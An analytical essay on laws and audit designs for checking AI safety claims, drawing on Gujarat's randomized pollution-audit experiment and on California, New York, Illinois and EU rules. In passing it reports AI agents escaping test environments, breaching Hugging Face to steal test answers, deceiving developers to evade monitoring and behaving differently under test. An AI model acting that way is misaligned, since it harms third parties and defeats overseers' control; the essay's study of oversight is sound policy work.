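Outsiders can use warning signs to decide where to look, but the signs don't give anyone access to documents or the power to stop a deployment. A law can provide both, and its drafters must decide whether a regulator has to prove that an organization put its own interests ahead of safety, or only that it deployed a system without adequate safety evidence.

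### Regulating evidence or motive

Motive is slow and expensive to prove. In the Robodebt case, Australia's anti-corruption commission made its findings of corrupt conduct 11 years after cabinet approved the scheme. Most organizations also have several motives. An insurer that saves money with an algorithm may also believe the algorithm spares patients needless weeks in a nursing home, and a regulator would have to show which motive led to the decision.

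Under a rule about evidence, an inspector can use dated files to determine whether the organization ran a test, whether it did so before the decision, who checked the result, and whether the result was within the limit. The inspector doesn't have to establish what an executive was thinking. The rule also covers honest mistakes and tests that nobody ran, which can hurt people as much as a deliberate override.

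An organization can comply with a testing rule by filing a sound test and then ignore the result, unless the rule attaches a consequence to a bad one. The rule also covers only harms that somebody thought to measure. It can't distinguish a careful trade-off from an indifferent one if both produce the same paperwork, although the remedies differ. Training, for example, helps staff who have misread a statute but doesn't remove a financial incentive to ignore it.

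A law can reduce how much a regulator has to prove about motive, even where someone may have lied and motive matters most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were both in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The state can therefore defeat the exemption by showing that a statement was unreasonable, whatever the company's executives believed.

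### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a rule can make safety checks more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution board. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type there, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

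Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
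- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

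A 20 percent chance of a back-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the colleges select each one independently, the chance that they repeat at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

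The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued at plants under the new rules, where auditors placed 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

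The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent for air and water pollutants. In the original paper, the reduction is mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution is small and statistically insignificant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

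The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, where honest reports changed behavior because the plants had reason to expect a penalty. When the board's own inspectors found a reading above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for readings of up to 1.5 times the limit.

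The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each part is weak alone. An auditor can take higher pay without doing more work, and back-checks have less effect if plants can still choose an auditor known for leniency. Reported pollution did jump when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost US$1,300 per plant and brought benefits of US$7,300, though they warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions. The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the study.

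More inspections alone achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment that doubled the inspection rate for some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues used a model based on the results to estimate that inspections of plants the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Random checks help keep auditors honest, but a regulator looking for the worst offenders should also use what it already knows.

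The Gujarat design suits some AI systems better than others. It needs a result that a second team can reproduce, a limit that defines failure, and enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. Independent doctors could recheck a random sample of an insurer's denials, and a second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates, though New York City's law on hiring algorithms sets no limit to compare them with. For frontier models, a second team can rerun a test, but developers set their own thresholds, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently during it. Few organizations can evaluate such models, whereas 42 audit firms were active in Gujarat in the first year.

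### When companies keep promises they made voluntarily

Companies sometimes follow through on safety promises without an outside auditor. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if no explicit threat of punishment had prompted it. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can use an organization's willingness to comply but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

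Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so facilities that kept their promises may have differed in other ways. The result is still discouraging for a system that relies on voluntary safety frameworks, because they would work least well at companies with the worst records. It also suggests that regulators can strengthen voluntary promises by watching closely, even if they rarely impose fines.

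### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some of that surveillance. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in it can violate the law. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model.

The developer still chooses its own commitments, including its thresholds, and may change them, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Publication would make it easier to notice that a company had dropped a threshold after a close call, but would not prevent the company from dropping it. Vague commitments would also be hard to enforce.

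California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

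These definitions could leave out incidents like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The models took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Assuming nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the models had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

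The deadline also allows more time than it appears to because it starts at discovery. A company that monitors its models poorly discovers incidents later and so has longer to report them. OpenAI's models began to break out on July 9, and at least a week passed before the company realized that they were responsible. Even if the law covered the breach, a report filed 22 days after the escape began, on July 31, could have been on time.

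The law may also miss important models. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and only encourages incident reports on smaller ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, more efficient training was enough to put those models outside these requirements without any evasion.

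New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. A gap in one state's definitions is therefore likely to exist in the other two.

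Outsiders may learn little from the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from public records requests, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it leaves journalists and researchers dependent on leaks.

Whistleblower protection is the part of SB 53 most likely to expose an override, because usually only insiders know that executives rejected a warning. SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the relevant authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

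That list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect someone like Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. To be protected, the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring would have needed reasonable cause to believe, before anything had gone wrong, that weak monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

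### Who investigates an incident

Explaining why an incident happened takes more than a report that it did. METR had documented 44 cases by May 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months. No law described here guarantees investigators this access, so it depends on the company's consent.

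Public databases can't replace incident investigations, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), because they usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. That reasoning may show how an attack succeeded or that the agent planned to cheat. The paper recommends that developers and the organizations using agents keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators. Otherwise, a company could defeat an inquiry by routinely deleting its logs.

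Both proposals are better suited to explaining a model's behavior than a company's decisions. METR's central questions are what drove the agent and how training produced it. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into features of the system, the context in which it worked, and errors in the agent's processing. An aviation method they cite as a model also has categories for organizational influences and unsafe supervision, which an inquiry into motive would need too. Investigators of the July breach would have to ask who received the June alert, who could have stopped the test, and what that person knew about the release date.

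### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an annual independent audit to the model used in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

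An audit could catch a developer that publishes a framework and doesn't follow it. It is less likely to catch one that follows a weak framework, because the requirement, as Latham & Watkins describes it, is for a compliance audit. A developer could pass by applying a vague threshold exactly as written.

The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a vendor's summary, reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. A ban on owning shares doesn't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again next year. Gujarat limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant, but auditors still falsified readings.

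Illinois could adopt more of the Gujarat design before 2028. The state could choose the auditor, collect the fee from developers, and pay a second team to repeat a few of the tests. Reassigning auditors every year might work badly because each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such markets. They also note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, but that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

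### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the EU market, fine their providers and evaluate the models itself rather than rely on an auditor, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

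These powers come closest to Gujarat's back-checks, because an official evaluation can contradict a company's own. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. It is uncertain whether the law covers such tests, because some lawyers argue that its exemption for research applies to them. If they are right, a developer could avoid scrutiny by keeping its riskiest model in-house and calling the work research.

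California's law does cover internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. However, the state can't learn from these summaries about dangers that a developer failed to assess.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory and a waiting period

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, which announced Anthropic's pause, also proposed a federal law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. As of early December 2026, the plan was only a proposal.

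Evaluators inside a company could see internal warnings and unreleased models before an incident. OpenAI has agreed to admit four outside organizations, but it did so voluntarily. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to share its assumptions. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when their incentives changed, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

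The waiting period would reduce the pressure that left one week for GPT-4o's catastrophic risk tests. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger", because a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggers the wait. A company could also wait 90 days and learn nothing if it ran no tests.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable, because a rich company can afford assessments that would burden a smaller rival. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would most disadvantage the company whose strongest model is most useful for research, which could be Anthropic. A legislature can also limit the burden on small companies, as California did by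 reserving its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue.

A more general objection is that delay withholds benefits. Doctors who wait for an AI scribe keep doing paperwork, and patients may lose time with them. A delay is worth its cost if

p × r × H > B × T

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, r the chance that a review finds and fixes it in time, H the harm the fault would cause, B the benefit per day, and T the number of days. Suppose a system would bring $5 million in benefits a day and the wait is 75 days, so that waiting costs $375 million. If there is a 2 percent chance of a fault that would cause $50 billion in harm, and the review would catch half of such faults, waiting prevents an expected $500 million in harm. If the review would catch only 30 percent, the expected saving falls to $300 million and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

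The objection is therefore strongest against a delay for a ceremonial review, where r is close to zero. It is weaker against Amodei's waiting period than against a delayed release, because customers could use the new model during the wait and would lose only the benefits of getting the next one sooner.

### Contracts and courts

A public agency or hospital can get some of this access through its contract, without a new law. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it could demand the right to test the system before buying it and after every update, to keep activity logs, and to cancel if the system fails.

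The contract should state what counts as failure. Ontario set no minimum accuracy score when it chose AI scribes, whereas Amsterdam decided in advance how it would judge its welfare fraud model. Vendors may tune their systems to the test cases, so the buyer should keep some cases secret. A buyer can also refuse to pay reviewers a share of the savings from denied care. Access rights won't help if the buyer doesn't want to know whether the system fails.

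Courts can reveal a company's motives by ordering it to hand over records that no published audit would contain, such as UnitedHealth's staff evaluations. But lawsuits are slow, and a company can settle before the documents become public. Laws that require companies to keep records make litigation more useful. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years.

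### Matching rules to warning signs

Each of the warning signs in the earlier cases calls for a different comparison, and an investigator needs access to both sides of it.

| Warning sign | Rule that could expose it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| No result can disqualify the system | Minimum scores in procurement | The scoring scheme and the lowest accuracy score that could still win |
| The organization counts savings before it finishes testing | Court disclosure | The dates of budget papers and of the first test results |
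| It relabels a system or drops a threshold | SB 53's published justifications | The date of the change and the latest test results |
| Reviewers decide faster than they could read | Court disclosure | Time records and the length of the files |
| Few people appeal, but most of them win | Random back-checks, as in Gujarat | Decisions that nobody appealed and an independent reviewer's decisions on the same cases |
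| A review relied on the organization's own assurances | EU evaluations; auditors whom the state assigns | The original result and a repeat test |
| Questions about harm are blank | Access for auditors or embedded evaluators | The published form and the internal test files |
| Safety staff resign and criticize it | Whistleblower protection | The original warning and the reply |

The table omits waiting periods because they provide time for these comparisons but don't reveal anything themselves. It also omits incident reports, which can show that a safety process failed but not whether it could have affected the decision.

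### Whether more rules produce more ceremony

Adding all these rules at once could make matters worse. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that regulation can increase an organization's visible governance (committees, policies and compliance roles) while reducing its actual control over AI (the ability to change, limit or switch off a system).

Frimpong describes four ways this could happen. New duties divide authority among legal, compliance, ethics and technical staff until nobody is clearly responsible for the decision. Organizations create committees that look responsible but have no veto. Organizations also depend on vendors' systems that they can't inspect, while remaining accountable for the results. Finally, the accumulated procedures can leave people unable to act, which Frimpong calls authority paralysis.

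This goes further than decoupling, because adding a committee would make a bad system harder to stop. Suppose an engineer could once halt a faulty model alone and now needs approval from five departments. If each department independently approves a justified halt 90 percent of the time, all five will do so only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

of the time. Requiring the same five approvals for a launch would have the opposite effect and make launches harder. The effect of extra approvals therefore depends on whether people need them to start a system or to stop it.

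The hypothesis is untested. Frimpong presents it as a conceptual framework for later research and does not claim that inversion happens in every organization. Gujarat's audits before the reform show that strict rules can coexist with false reports, but not that the rules reduced the board's control. The reform improved reporting by adding checks, which is evidence against a general claim that more regulation backfires. Under the reform, plants no longer chose their auditors or controlled the fee, but they were not asked to set up another internal committee.

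A proper test would measure control directly, for example by timing how long an organization takes to shut down a system in an unannounced drill, before and after a new rule takes effect. Comparing states would reveal little, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois will apply to the same few frontier developers. Hospitals and public agencies would be better subjects because there are many of them, so a regulator could introduce a rule in a random half first, as the researchers did with Gujarat's factories.
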